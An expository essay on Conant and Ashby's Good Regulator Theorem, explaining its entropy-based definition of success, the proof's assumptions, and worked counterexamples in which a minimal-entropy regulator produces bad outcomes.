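# The Good Regulator Theorem, its limits and its counterexamples

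## Regulation, outcomes and entropy

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Conant and Ashby (1970) published it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They use "regulator" to mean anything that responds to a changing situation so as to keep the results in order, such as a control tower handling air traffic or a brain keeping the body alive. Taken literally, the title claims that nothing can control a system well without being, or containing, some likeness of that system.

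In the proof, Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful when its results are as predictable as possible, and they measure predictability by entropy, a quantity from information theory. This measure doesn't depend on whether the results are good, so a regulator that reliably brings about an outcome nobody wants can count as successful. Much of the later argument over the theorem is about this difference between predictable and good results, and most of the rest is about how little the proof requires of a "model".

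W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics. He held a post in biophysics and electrical engineering at the University of Illinois from 1960 until he retired in 1970, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*. Roger Conant worked in information engineering at the university's Chicago site. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) lists him among the graduates of the university's Biological Computer Laboratory, the leading American centre for cybernetics in the 1960s.

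When Conant and Ashby wrote their paper, researchers were already modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormone balances of pregnant sheep and the flow of money among banks, in the hope that a model might help. Conant and Ashby wanted to show that a model was necessary, so that designers of regulators need not fear that someone would later call their modelling a waste of time.

In cybernetics, the result has the status of a law. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* states the law in almost the same words as the paper's title. In *Requisite Complexity*, written for a collection of foundational papers in complexity science, Crutchfield re-examined the paper in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory.

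Conant and Ashby concluded in their abstract that if every good regulator must be a model, so must the brain. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) traces the theorem's influence into present-day cognitive science, including some work on the free energy principle, the theory that organisms persist by keeping their sensory states unsurprising. *The Markov blankets of life*, a paper in that tradition, argues that an organism becomes a model of its environment over time, and presents this as entirely consistent with the theorem. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) applies the theorem to any living organism capable of adaptive control over its environment.

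People who study agents in the abstract want to know what a competent agent must have learned about the world. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites the theorem as the classical statement on this question. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites it for the claim that regulation requires modelling, but adds that earlier results of this kind rely on strong axioms, cover only specialised and exactly optimal regulation, or do not show what an agent must represent. Both papers, like *Bootstrapping*, take the theorem to mean what its title says. Its meaning in the proof depends on a few definitions.

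### The hunter and the pheasant

Conant and Ashby took their description of regulation from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), and their main illustration is a hunter who fires at a pheasant as it flies past. The bird's angle of approach, the hunter's stance, the wind and the light all vary, but a good hunter adjusts to them and hits the bird.

Five variables describe the episode. Conant and Ashby also apply them to an airport, which helps to show how general they are.

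| Symbol | Part | Hunter and pheasant | Airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Disturbances | Angle of the bird, posture of the hunter, wind, lighting | Snow, varying demand, mechanical emergencies |
| S | System | Everything in the motion of bird and gun outside the hunter's brain | Positions of aircraft, fuel left in their tanks |
| R | Regulator | The variables in the hunter's brain | Events in the control tower |
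| Z | Outcomes | Every way the shot can turn out | Every event that may occur, good or bad |
| G | Goal set, a subset of Z | The shot hits the bird | The good events |

The hunter's own posture is a disturbance, and the gun in his hands belongs to the system. The line between regulator and system separates the part that responds from everything it has to respond to, rather than the hunter's body from its surroundings. A different analyst could draw the line elsewhere.

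Three mappings link the variables. One, φ, takes each disturbance to a state of the system. Another, ρ, takes each disturbance to an action of the regulator. The last, ψ, takes the action and the system state together and gives the outcome, so that Z = ψ(R, S). A regulator is then good, for a given goal set, when

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) is in G for every disturbance d.

The word "every" makes this strict, so a hunter who misses one pheasant in a thousand fails. The scheme is otherwise permissive. Conant and Ashby point out that the relations need not be linear or continuous, that the variables need not be numbers, and that the scheme can include regulators with memory if the analyst defines the sets suitably.

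The theorem needs only part of this apparatus, and its proof omits D. The system S becomes a random variable with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds to S, and ψ determines the outcome Z. Because ψ is deterministic, all the uncertainty about Z comes from the system and from any randomness the regulator adds. The proof also assumes that the regulator, unlike a real hunter squinting into the sun, sees exactly which state the system is in. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, points out this assumption, which is easy to miss.

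### Three measures of success

One test of a regulator is whether every outcome falls inside the goal set G. Many people would give this test if asked what regulation is for, and it is still used. Virgo and colleagues build their own theory on a "good set". In their example, a thermostat is good if it keeps the room between 19 °C and 25 °C.

Conant and Ashby mention a second criterion, for outcomes on a numerical scale. Regulation is successful by this criterion if the root-mean-square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared deviation, is small. An engineer holding a voltage steady would probably use this criterion, because a large error does much more harm than a small one.

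The third criterion, which Conant and Ashby adopt, is that the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is small. They define successful regulation as equivalent to "H(Z) is minimal", and the rest of the proof does not use the goal set. "Minimal" here means as low as any regulator could achieve in the given situation, which may be above zero.

Conant and Ashby chose entropy because it applies even when an observer can only classify the outcome, not measure it. Their examples are the species of fish that a trawler catches and the chain of amino acids that a ribosome (the cell's protein-building machinery) produces. Cod and herring have no average, and no number expresses how far a herring deviates from a cod, so a root-mean-square makes no sense for them. But each species has a probability of being caught, and entropy can be calculated from those probabilities alone.

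Entropy works for outcomes without a scale. That is a fair reason to prefer it to the root-mean-square, but not to the goal set, which also works for such outcomes. For example, a trawler captain's goal can be to catch cod. Conant and Ashby do not argue for entropy over the goal set. They observe that the measures tend to agree when outcomes lie on an additive scale, since an outcome that never varies has zero entropy and zero root-mean-square, but they concede in a parenthesis that a mathematician can devise examples in which the measures are essentially independent. The agreement at zero holds if deviations are measured from the average outcome. If they are measured from a target, an outcome that never varies but is off the target has zero entropy and a root-mean-square above zero.

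### Entropy in bits

Entropy in this sense is Claude Shannon's measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes z with probabilities p(z),

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all outcomes that have some chance of happening. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The quantity −log₂ p(z) is larger the less likely the outcome: 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth. H(Z) is the average of that quantity over the outcomes.

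Suppose that the hunter's shot has two possible outcomes, hit and miss.

- If he always hits, one outcome has probability 1, and H(Z) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits.
- If he hits half the time, H(Z) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the highest value that two outcomes allow.
- If he hits nine times in ten, H(Z) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so a hunter who misses nine times in ten also scores 0.469 bits. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which compares the theorem with two related results, lists among its limitations that tying success to the entropy of Z can reward trivial but predictable outcomes.

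The examples that Conant and Ashby left to the mathematician are easy to construct. Suppose one heating system leaves a room at 0 °C or 40 °C with equal probability, and another leaves it at one of eight equally likely temperatures, from 20.0 °C to 20.7 °C in steps of 0.1 °C. The first has an entropy of 1 bit and a root-mean-square deviation of 20 degrees from its average. The second has an entropy of 3 bits and a deviation of about 0.23 degrees. The first system therefore regulates better by entropy, even though anyone living in the room would prefer the second.

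Outcomes can also stay within the goal set while their entropy is high. A room that spends equal time at each of the seven whole-degree readings from 19 °C to 25 °C never leaves Virgo and colleagues' good set, yet its entropy is log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* recommends treating low outcome entropy as a "necessary and/or desirable" condition for good regulation, but not a sufficient one. This example suggests that "necessary" is too strong, at least when Z records whole degrees. If Z records only "in range" or "out of range", the same room has an entropy of zero. The entropy therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes, and the choice of Z can restore some of the information about which outcomes are wanted that the entropy formula leaves out.

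In the 1950s Ashby built a theory of regulation around "variety", the number of distinct possibilities in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number. When all the possibilities are equally likely, the logarithm equals the Shannon entropy, and *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) defines variety by the entropy formula. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what a regulator with few responses can do. Suppose pheasants come from four directions with equal probability (2 bits of variety), the hunter has only two responses (at most 1 bit), and for any fixed response the four directions lead to four different results. Then no strategy can reduce the variety of outcomes below 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

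The law of requisite variety specifies how many different responses a regulator needs, but not how those responses should correspond to what is happening in the system. The 1970 theorem addresses that correspondence, which is why Principia Cybernetica Web describes it as a stronger version of the law.

### Policies

To compare regulators, Conant and Ashby describe each one's behavior with a conditional probability distribution, P(R|S), which gives the probability of every action in every state of the system. Such a distribution is now usually called a policy. Given fixed probabilities for the system states, the policy determines the probability of every outcome, and therefore H(Z).

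For example, in a simplified hunt with two states, the pheasant comes from the left or the right, each with probability one half. The hunter swings his gun left or right, and he hits if he swings towards the bird. His policy consists of two numbers, the probability that he swings left when the bird comes from the left and the probability that he swings left when it comes from the right.

| Policy | Swings left, bird from left | Swings left, bird from right | Chance of a hit | H(Z) |
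|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the bird | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Towards the bird nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.469 bits |
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The chance of a hit in the second row is the sum of the chances in each state, weighted by the state's probability. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 for birds from the left plus 0.5 × 0.9 for birds from the right, or 0.9 in total.

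A policy is deterministic when every probability in it is 0 or 1. The state then determines the action, so R is a function of S. "Always towards the bird" is deterministic. So is "always left", even though a hunter who follows it ignores the bird, because a function may give the same value for every input. A deterministic policy is not necessarily successful, since "always left" scores no better than the coin toss.

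Randomness does not always raise the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a system state in which two actions lead to the same outcome. If the hunter has a double-barrelled gun and either barrel would bring down a bird from the right, he can always fire the first barrel, always fire the second, or toss a coin to choose. The bird falls in all three cases and H(Z) is the same, but only the first two policies are deterministic. Conant and Ashby regard this kind of randomness as unnecessary complexity, and their theorem describes the regulators that avoid it.

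## What Conant and Ashby proved and what they claimed

Conant and Ashby's theorem is that "the simplest optimal regulator R of a reguland S" produces events "related to the events S by a mapping h: S → R". "Reguland" is their word for the system. "Optimal" means that H(Z) is minimal, and "simplest" means free of needless randomness. So among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest always take the same action whenever the system is in the same state.

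To get from there to the title, Conant and Ashby needed a definition of "model", and they had trouble finding one. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which everyone would accept as a model, then a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and then a subway map that keeps only the connections between stations. They found no natural boundary between models and everything else. Isomorphism, a one-to-one correspondence that preserves structure, did not give them a single definition, because mathematicians use many versions of it. They conceded that an author might seem able to make almost any assertion true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions. They settled on one case that they thought worth stating, in which "the regulator's actions are merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

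In their abstract, Conant and Ashby claim more than this by describing the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system. An isomorphism would map different states to different actions, but a function can map several states to the same action. For example, a hunter who swings left whether a bird comes from the left or the far left acts as a function of the bird's direction, but nobody could recover the direction from his swing. The proof establishes only a function, and critics dispute whether such a function should be called a model.

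### What the proof assumes

The proof depends on four assumptions. The first is that ψ is deterministic, so each pair of action and state has exactly one outcome. A gust that deflects the shot after the hunter fires seems to break this assumption. An analyst can restore it by including the gust in the system state, but that makes the second assumption harder to accept.

That second assumption is that the regulator's action can depend on the full system state, including gusts. Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example in which the 1970 theorem does not apply because the regulator can see only the first five bits of a ten-bit state.

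The assumption comes in when the proof drops the disturbances, D, and has the regulator respond to S instead. John Wentworth, in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), points out that this changes the problem and that Conant and Ashby don't comment on it. He adds that the proof still works if the regulator's input is something other than S, as long as S can be reconstructed exactly from that input.

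The third assumption is that the probabilities of the system states, P(S), stay fixed. The fourth is that all optimal policies produce the same outcome distribution. Conant and Ashby mention that very different outcome distributions can share the minimal entropy, but they set this possibility aside because it would "merely complicate" the proof.

### The proof

Conant and Ashby show that a regulator that has reached minimum outcome entropy cannot, in the same state s, sometimes take an action r₁ that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes an action r₂ that leads to a different outcome, z₂. If it did, a change of policy would lower the entropy further.

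Let a be the total probability of z₁ and b the total probability of z₂, counted over all system states, and label the two outcomes so that a is at least as large as b. Now let the regulator take r₁ a little more often in state s, and r₂ correspondingly less often. The probability of z₁ rises to a + δ and that of z₂ falls to b − δ. Every other outcome keeps its old probability, so only two terms of the entropy formula change:

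−(a + δ) log₂(a + δ) − (b − δ) log₂(b − δ).

The rate at which this sum changes as δ grows is

log₂[(b − δ) / (a + δ)].

For any δ above zero, b − δ is smaller than a + δ, so the fraction is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. The entropy therefore falls throughout the shift, until the regulator no longer uses r₂ in state s. But the regulator was supposed to have reached the minimum already, so the supposition was false.

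Conant and Ashby leave out the calculus and appeal to the "useful and fundamental" property that making two probabilities more unequal always lowers entropy. The argument also works if z₁ and z₂ are equally likely. The regulator can then favour either one, and as *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* notes, the favoured outcome becomes more likely than the other once the regulator picks it more often.

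This gives the paper's lemma, which says that in each state with nonzero probability, all the actions an optimal regulator ever takes lead to the same outcome. The state therefore determines the outcome but not necessarily the action, because the regulator may still choose at random between actions with the same outcome.

The last step of the proof removes randomness from the regulator's policy. For each state, Conant and Ashby pick one of the actions the regulator sometimes takes and have it always take that action. The outcome in that state stays the same, so H(Z) stays the same and the new regulator is still optimal. Its policy is now deterministic, and they call it the simplest optimal policy "in an obvious sense".

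Almost all the mathematics is in the lemma. The last step adds the useful fact that a regulator loses nothing by being deterministic. Conant and Ashby use "simplest" only to rule out randomized policies, and they measure complexity in no other way. Suppose that the hunter with a double-barrelled gun fires the first barrel at birds whose angle is an even number of degrees and the second at birds whose angle is odd, and that either barrel would work for every bird. He takes one action in each state, so he counts as a simplest regulator, although always firing the first barrel would be simpler by any ordinary standard.

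The change from D to S matters here too. The hunter might choose his barrel by whether a breeze comes from the east or the west, even if the breeze is too faint to affect the bird or the shot. His action is then a function of the disturbances, with no coin toss involved. But he fires the first barrel on some days and the second on others in the same system state, so his policy appears random when written as P(R|S), and he is needlessly complex by the theorem's standard.

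### Harwood's three-state example

Harwood's tutorial works through a case with three equally likely system states, three actions and three outcomes. In state s₁, action r₁ leads to outcome z₁ and action r₂ leads to z₃. In s₂, actions r₂ and r₃ both lead to z₁. In s₃, the regulators below all take an action that leads to z₁, so they differ only in the first two states.

| Regulator | Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | P(z₁) | P(z₃) | H(Z) |
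|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r₁ or r₂, by coin toss | r₂ | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.65 bits |
| B | r₁ | r₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| C | r₁ | r₂ or r₃, at random | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| D | r₁ | r₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

Regulator A ends in z₃ only when the state is s₁ and the coin picks r₂, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Its outcome entropy is

(5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 = 0.219 + 0.431 = 0.65 bits.

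The lemma implies that A is not optimal, because its two actions in s₁ lead to different outcomes. Since z₁ is the more common outcome overall, A can lower its outcome entropy by taking r₁ more often in s₁. The entropy drops to 0.41 bits if A takes r₁ there three times in four, and to zero if A always does, which makes it regulator B. Always taking r₂ in s₁ instead raises the entropy to 0.92 bits, even though the regulator is then deterministic.

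C also randomises, but the lemma allows this because the two actions it chooses between have the same outcome. C is as successful as B but less simple. Replacing the random choice with one of the two actions gives either B or D. Both are simplest optimal regulators, so the theorem's "simplest optimal regulator" need not be unique.

### When no regulator can make the outcome certain

In Harwood's example the best policies reduce the entropy to zero. In many situations no policy can do this, and the probabilities of the system states then affect which function is best.

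A hypothetical airport has one runway beside a lake. Landplanes can land only on the runway and seaplanes only on the lake, whatever the control tower tells them. Amphibious aircraft can use either and go where the tower sends them. The outcome, Z, is the surface the next arrival lands on. One arrival in five is amphibious, and the table gives H(Z), in bits, for three mixes of the remaining traffic.

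| Where the tower sends amphibious aircraft | 50% landplanes, 30% seaplanes | 30% landplanes, 50% seaplanes | 40% of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the runway | 0.88 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Coin toss | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Always the lake | 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

With the first mix, the tower minimizes entropy by sending every amphibious aircraft to the runway, which is already the busier surface. The tower must count all traffic when it compares the two surfaces. If it sends 60% of amphibious arrivals to the lake, 58% of all landings still happen on the runway, so moving amphibious aircraft to the runway lowers the entropy.

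With the second mix, the best policy is the reverse. Conant and Ashby foresaw this. They comment that if P(S) changes slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which it is roughly constant, and the mapping h changes along with it. Harwood writes in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that changing the probabilities "will not change the properties of a good regulator". This is also correct, because a simplest optimal regulator is a function of the state whatever the probabilities are. A change in the probabilities can still change which function it is.

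The fourth assumption excludes the third mix, in which sending all the amphibious aircraft to the runway and sending them all to the lake are both optimal but produce different outcome distributions, 60–40 and 40–60. The theorem still holds, because the lemma applies to each optimal policy separately. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* also concludes that the assumption is unnecessary. Conant and Ashby were therefore right that it does no harm to the proof, but it hides the fact that two equally predictable sets of outcomes may not be equally desirable.

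### From optional to compulsory

Conant and Ashby believed that they had changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". If the theorem holds, a designer who succeeds will end up with a model even if she tries to do without one. Suppose that an engineer never draws a diagram of the system and just adjusts the regulator until nobody can improve it. Once she has also removed any needless randomness, the regulator's actions are a function of the system's states, which makes it a model in the paper's sense. Conant and Ashby write that the model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". The proof doesn't depend on what the regulator is made of or how it works inside, so they felt able to apply it to both control towers and brains. They also extend it to regulators that react only after an error has occurred, though critics dispute that extension.

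The title still claims too much. In their first comment on the theorem, Conant and Ashby concede that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands", and add that the exceptions are all unnecessarily complex. Regulator C in Harwood's example is one such exception. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the paper does not strictly show what its title claims, even in its own terms, because it covers only some good regulators.

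The concession hardly matters for a designed regulator, because the designer can always choose a function over an equally good policy that randomises. It matters more for the brain, because nobody chose its policy, and the proof gives no reason to expect evolution or experience to remove harmless randomness. The abstract allows for this by qualifying its claim about the brain with "so far as it is to be successful and efficient", but the title omits this condition.

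Conant and Ashby's second comment, that the search for the best regulator is a search among the functions from S to R, does follow from the proof. The theorem narrows a designer's choice from a continuous range of policies, with a probability to set for every action in every state, to a finite set of functions, provided that the numbers of states and actions are finite. Three states and three actions allow 3³ = 27 functions, but twenty states and ten actions allow 10²⁰. To score any of these functions without trying it out, the designer also has to know ψ and P(S), which the theorem doesn't supply.

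Conant and Ashby's advice to designers follows only in part from their theorem. They imagine someone about to build a regulator for the traffic round an airport, and their advice on how to start is "A model will be needed; let's build one." The model in this advice is a description of the traffic flows that the designer makes before building the regulator, whereas the model in the theorem is the finished regulator's own pattern of responses. An engineer who found the best pattern by trial and error would satisfy the theorem without ever making such a description. Making one first is probably sensible for a system as complicated as an airport, but the proof doesn't establish that it is necessary.

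*Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* says the proof shows that an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves as if it first works out the state of the system and then uses that to choose its action. The regulator need not contain this calculation. Harwood makes the same point in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* when he calls the result behavioural and not structural. The theorem constrains which actions go with which states, and any mechanism that produces the right pairs satisfies it.

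This matters most for the claim about the brain, which is the boldest in the paper. Conant and Ashby compare the study of the brain in their day with the study of the heart two centuries earlier, when people assumed that whatever the heart did was the right way to pump. Engineers had since learned enough about pumps to know what a heart should do and to measure how efficiently it does it. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem would do the same for the brain and be the foundation of a "theoretical neurology". They held that the brain models its environment because "it must", so experimenters would know this in advance and could look for how it does so and measure how well.

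That "must" holds only for a brain that meets the conditions of the proof, as Conant and Ashby acknowledge in a parenthesis. The brain would have to respond to the complete state of its environment, but it has only what the senses deliver. It would also have to reach the minimum of H(Z) exactly, because the lemma does not cover regulators that only come close. If regulator A in Harwood's example took r₁ 99% of the time, its outcome entropy would be about 0.03 bits, which most people would call excellent regulation, but its actions would not be a function of the state. They would be very nearly a function of the state, so a theorem about near-optimal regulators may be possible, but Conant and Ashby did not prove one.

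The abstract goes further, claiming that the brain proceeds "in learning, by the formation of a model (or models) of its environment". The proof doesn't deal with learning, because the regulator's policy doesn't develop over time and the argument only compares finished policies. Replying to a reader of his second post, Harwood confirms that the theorem and its generalisations concern optimal behaviour, not how a regulator learns it.

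## Regulators with minimal entropy and a bad outcome

Suppose that in a strong wind no hunter can hit more than nine pheasants in ten. A hunter who hits nine in ten has an outcome entropy of 0.469 bits. A hunter who never shoots hits none, so his outcome entropy is zero, and by Conant and Ashby's definition he is the better regulator.

Critics have published several examples in which a regulator passes the 1970 test of minimal entropy but produces a bad outcome. A useless regulator only ties with a useful one in the milder examples, but scores better in the more damaging ones.

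### Thermostats that hold the wrong temperature

Daniel Scholten, who wrote a beginner's primer on the theorem, imagined a thermostat that brings a room to 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty. Harwood retells the example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* and accepts that this thermostat is good by the entropy measure, although it would be useless in a house. Harwood adds in the comments that 35 °F would have worked equally well, since a room can also be too cold.

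A similar thermostat came up in the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. A commenter objected that minimising the entropy of Z makes its distribution narrow but does not determine where its centre should be. Harwood replied with the example of a thermostat that averages 25 °C by letting the temperature vary evenly between −25 °C and 75 °C. He pointed out that a better thermostat would keep the temperature in a narrower band around 25 °C. The commenter answered that a worse one could keep it in an equally narrow band around 40 °C.

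The table puts numbers on this exchange. The three-degree width of the narrow bands is an arbitrary choice.

| Thermostat | Equally likely readings | Average | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide band | Every whole degree from −25 °C to 75 °C | 25 °C | 6.66 bits |
| Narrow band, right temperature | 24, 25 and 26 °C | 25 °C | 1.58 bits |
| Narrow band, wrong temperature | 39, 40 and 41 °C | 40 °C | 1.58 bits |

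Harwood is right that entropy distinguishes the first two thermostats, which have the same average, but it doesn't distinguish the last two, as the commenter points out.

The reason is that H(Z) depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and not on what the outcomes are. If σ is any one-to-one relabelling of the outcomes, then

H(σ(Z)) = H(Z).

Adding 15 degrees to every reading of the good thermostat turns it into the bad one without changing any probabilities. A much more drastic relabelling, swapping "landed safely" and "crashed", turns an airport where every plane lands safely into one where every plane crashes, and the entropy is still the same.

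Replacing Shannon's formula with another measure that uses only the probabilities, such as the number of outcomes that ever occur or the probability of the most common one, would not help, because the same argument applies. Even the root-mean-square deviation from the average stays the same when every reading goes up by 15 degrees. A measure can rank 25 °C above 40 °C only if it includes information about which temperatures people want.

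A tie is a fairly weak objection, because a designer who finds several regulators with minimal entropy can choose the one she likes. Conant and Ashby's proof also excludes such ties by assumption. In an invented example, a thermostat controls a heater in a room, and the temperature outside is 0 °C or 10 °C with equal probability. The heater can make the room 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees warmer than outside.

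| Policy | Heat added at 0 °C outside | Heat added at 10 °C outside | Room temperature | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable | 20 degrees | 10 degrees | Always 20 °C | 0 bits |
| Warm | 30 degrees | 20 degrees | Always 30 °C | 0 bits |
| Hot | 40 degrees | 30 degrees | Always 40 °C | 0 bits |

This thermostat responds to the weather outside, as the 1970 setup requires, whereas a household thermostat senses the room (a difference that has caused a separate dispute). All three policies adjust the heat to the weather. The hot one does so as well as the comfortable one and is just as much a model in the 1970 sense, but it has the wrong target.

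The three policies lead to three different outcome distributions, each with zero entropy. But Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal policies produce the same outcome distribution, so the theorem as they state it does not strictly cover this thermostat.

The assumption makes the theorem simpler but doesn't make its regulators any better. It allows ties in entropy only between policies with the same outcome distribution. Those policies are equally good by any standard that depends only on how likely each outcome is, so it doesn't matter which one a designer picks. The choice could matter only when the outcome distributions differ, and the assumption excludes those ties.

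### Streets full of litter

A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* described a case in which the regulator with the lowest entropy produces a bad outcome. The streets of a city tend to fill with garbage. A regulator can work against this, but it sometimes fails because of random influences it can't see. If it does nothing, the streets are certain to be full of garbage, so doing nothing has the lowest entropy. The commenter complained that a regulator that leaves the streets full of trash would therefore count as a "good regulator" and be credited with having built a model of its environment.

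The comment contains no numbers, so suppose that the city has ten equally likely states and that cleaning works in nine of them.

| Policy | Chance of clean streets | Chance of litter | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean in every state | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.469 bits |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |

The assumption of a single optimal outcome distribution doesn't exclude this case. Litter is unavoidable in the tenth state, so no policy can guarantee clean streets. A policy can reach zero entropy only by leaving litter in all ten states.

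The commenter worried that the random influences conflict with the theorem's assumption of determinism, and suggested giving the regulator only a partial observation of the system. The ten-state version doesn't need this change because it treats the random influences as part of the system state and lets the regulator observe them, as the 1970 proof requires. Even with advance information about which days are hopeless, the regulator minimises entropy by staying idle on all the others. On a hopeless day it may clean or not, because the result is litter either way. A regulator that cleans only on hopeless days is therefore one of the theorem's simplest optimal regulators.

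The commenter also objected that the paper introduces regulation with a goal set and then switches to entropy. Jonas Moss, in *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022), noticed the same switch. Conant and Ashby announce the switch but barely warn the reader that a regulator can do better by one criterion and worse by the other.

*Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a short note about the theorem's relevance to reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a program learns from rewards), contains a similar example. A useless action, such as closing your eyes, might always lead to the same final state, and an optimal policy could then be to keep them closed. This policy beats the alternatives unless a person with open eyes could also make the final state certain, in which case it only ties. The policy has zero entropy only if the outcome Z is what the person sees. An air traffic controller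 who shuts his eyes makes his own view perfectly predictable, but not the positions of the aircraft.

The entropy criterion's preference for certain failure is a particular problem for the paper's claim about the brain, which Conant and Ashby describe as a regulator for its owner's survival. Suppose an animal has a nine in ten chance of surviving the winter if it forages, and is certain to starve if it stays in its den. If the outcomes are survival and death, the entropies are the same as in the example of the littered streets, and staying in the den counts as the more successful regulation because its outcome is certain.

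### A trawler that stays in port

A defender of the definition has one reply to the example of the littered streets. Cleaning fails in one state out of ten, so it doesn't pass the strict goal-set test either, which requires every outcome to be good. Perhaps nothing can regulate this city well, and giving a strange answer when all the options are bad is not a serious fault in a definition.

That reply doesn't apply if some policy always produces a good outcome. In an invented example based on Conant and Ashby's mention of trawling, the waters hold cod on half of a trawler's trips and herring on the other half. The captain knows which fish is there and is equally happy with either. He catches it if he fishes and catches nothing if he stays in port.

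| Action | Cod in the water (probability 0.5) | Herring in the water (probability 0.5) | H(Z) if he always does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Cod (good) | Herring (good) | 1 bit |
| Stay in port | No fish (bad) | No fish (bad) | 0 bits |

This example meets all four assumptions of the 1970 proof. The state and the action together determine the outcome, the captain sees the state, and the probabilities of the states are fixed. To check that there is only one optimal outcome distribution, let p be the probability that he fishes when there are cod and q the probability that he fishes when there are herring. The three outcomes then have these probabilities:

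- cod, p/2
- herring, q/2
- no fish, 1 − (p + q)/2.

Entropy is zero only when one outcome has probability 1. Neither p/2 nor q/2 can be more than one half, so that outcome has to be "no fish", which requires p = q = 0. The only captain with minimal outcome entropy is therefore one who never leaves port. A captain who always fishes comes home with a good catch every time and passes the goal-set test in full, but he has an entropy of 1 bit. (Both captains are constant regulators, and whether a constant regulator can be a model is a separate dispute.)

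Staying in port has the lower entropy because it always leads to the same bad outcome, while fishing can lead to two different good ones. The captain's score gets worse as the good outcomes become more varied. If the sea held eight equally common species and each trip caught one of them, always fishing would have an entropy of 3 bits.

The ribosome, another of Conant and Ashby's examples, raises the same difficulty. A cell needs many different proteins, and a working ribosome assembles whichever chain of amino acids its instructions specify. If Z is the chain, a ribosome that makes the same chain whatever its instructions has zero entropy, while a working one has high entropy. A chain is good if it matches the instructions, so a chain that is good in one state is bad in another. Moss's restatement of the problem allows for this by letting the set of good outcomes vary with the state.

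An analyst could reduce the problem by merging the good outcomes into one. If Z records only whether the trawler brings back any fish, always fishing has zero entropy, but so does staying in port. Minimizing entropy then no longer favors staying in port, but it doesn't favor fishing either, so the result is a tie like the one between the thermostats.

### Bad outcomes that are already common

In the streets and trawler examples, the better policy makes the outcome less predictable. A regulator can also minimise entropy by producing a bad outcome when it could have produced a good one with certainty in the same state.

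The hypothetical airport beside a lake can serve as an example. With a traffic mix of 50% landplanes, 30% seaplanes and 20% amphibious aircraft, the tower can direct only the amphibious aircraft. Suppose the runway has cracked and damages every aircraft that lands on it, while the lake is safe.

| Where the tower sends amphibious aircraft | Chance that an arrival is damaged | Chance that it is safe | H(Z) |
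|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked runway | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.881 bits |
| Coin toss | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.971 bits |
| Lake | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |

The tower still minimises entropy by sending amphibious aircraft to the runway, although it could land them all safely. Damage is already the more common outcome, so adding to it makes the overall result more predictable. Again, only one outcome distribution is optimal, so the proof's assumptions all hold.

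When 30% of the aircraft are landplanes and 50% are seaplanes, the best policy is again the reverse. The tower now sends the amphibious aircraft to safety, even though the runway, the lake and the amphibious aircraft have not changed.

A regulator that maximised expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, would not behave like this. If z(s) is the outcome that a deterministic policy produces in state s, and u is the value of an outcome, then

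expected utility = Σ P(s) u(z(s)).

Each state has its own term, so the regulator can choose the best action in one state without considering the others. If safe landings are worth more than damaged aircraft, the lake is always better for an amphibious aircraft. Entropy can take a similar form,

H(Z) = Σ P(s) [−log₂ p(z(s))],

but here p(z(s)) is the total probability of that outcome over all the states. The contribution of each state therefore depends on what the regulator does in every other.

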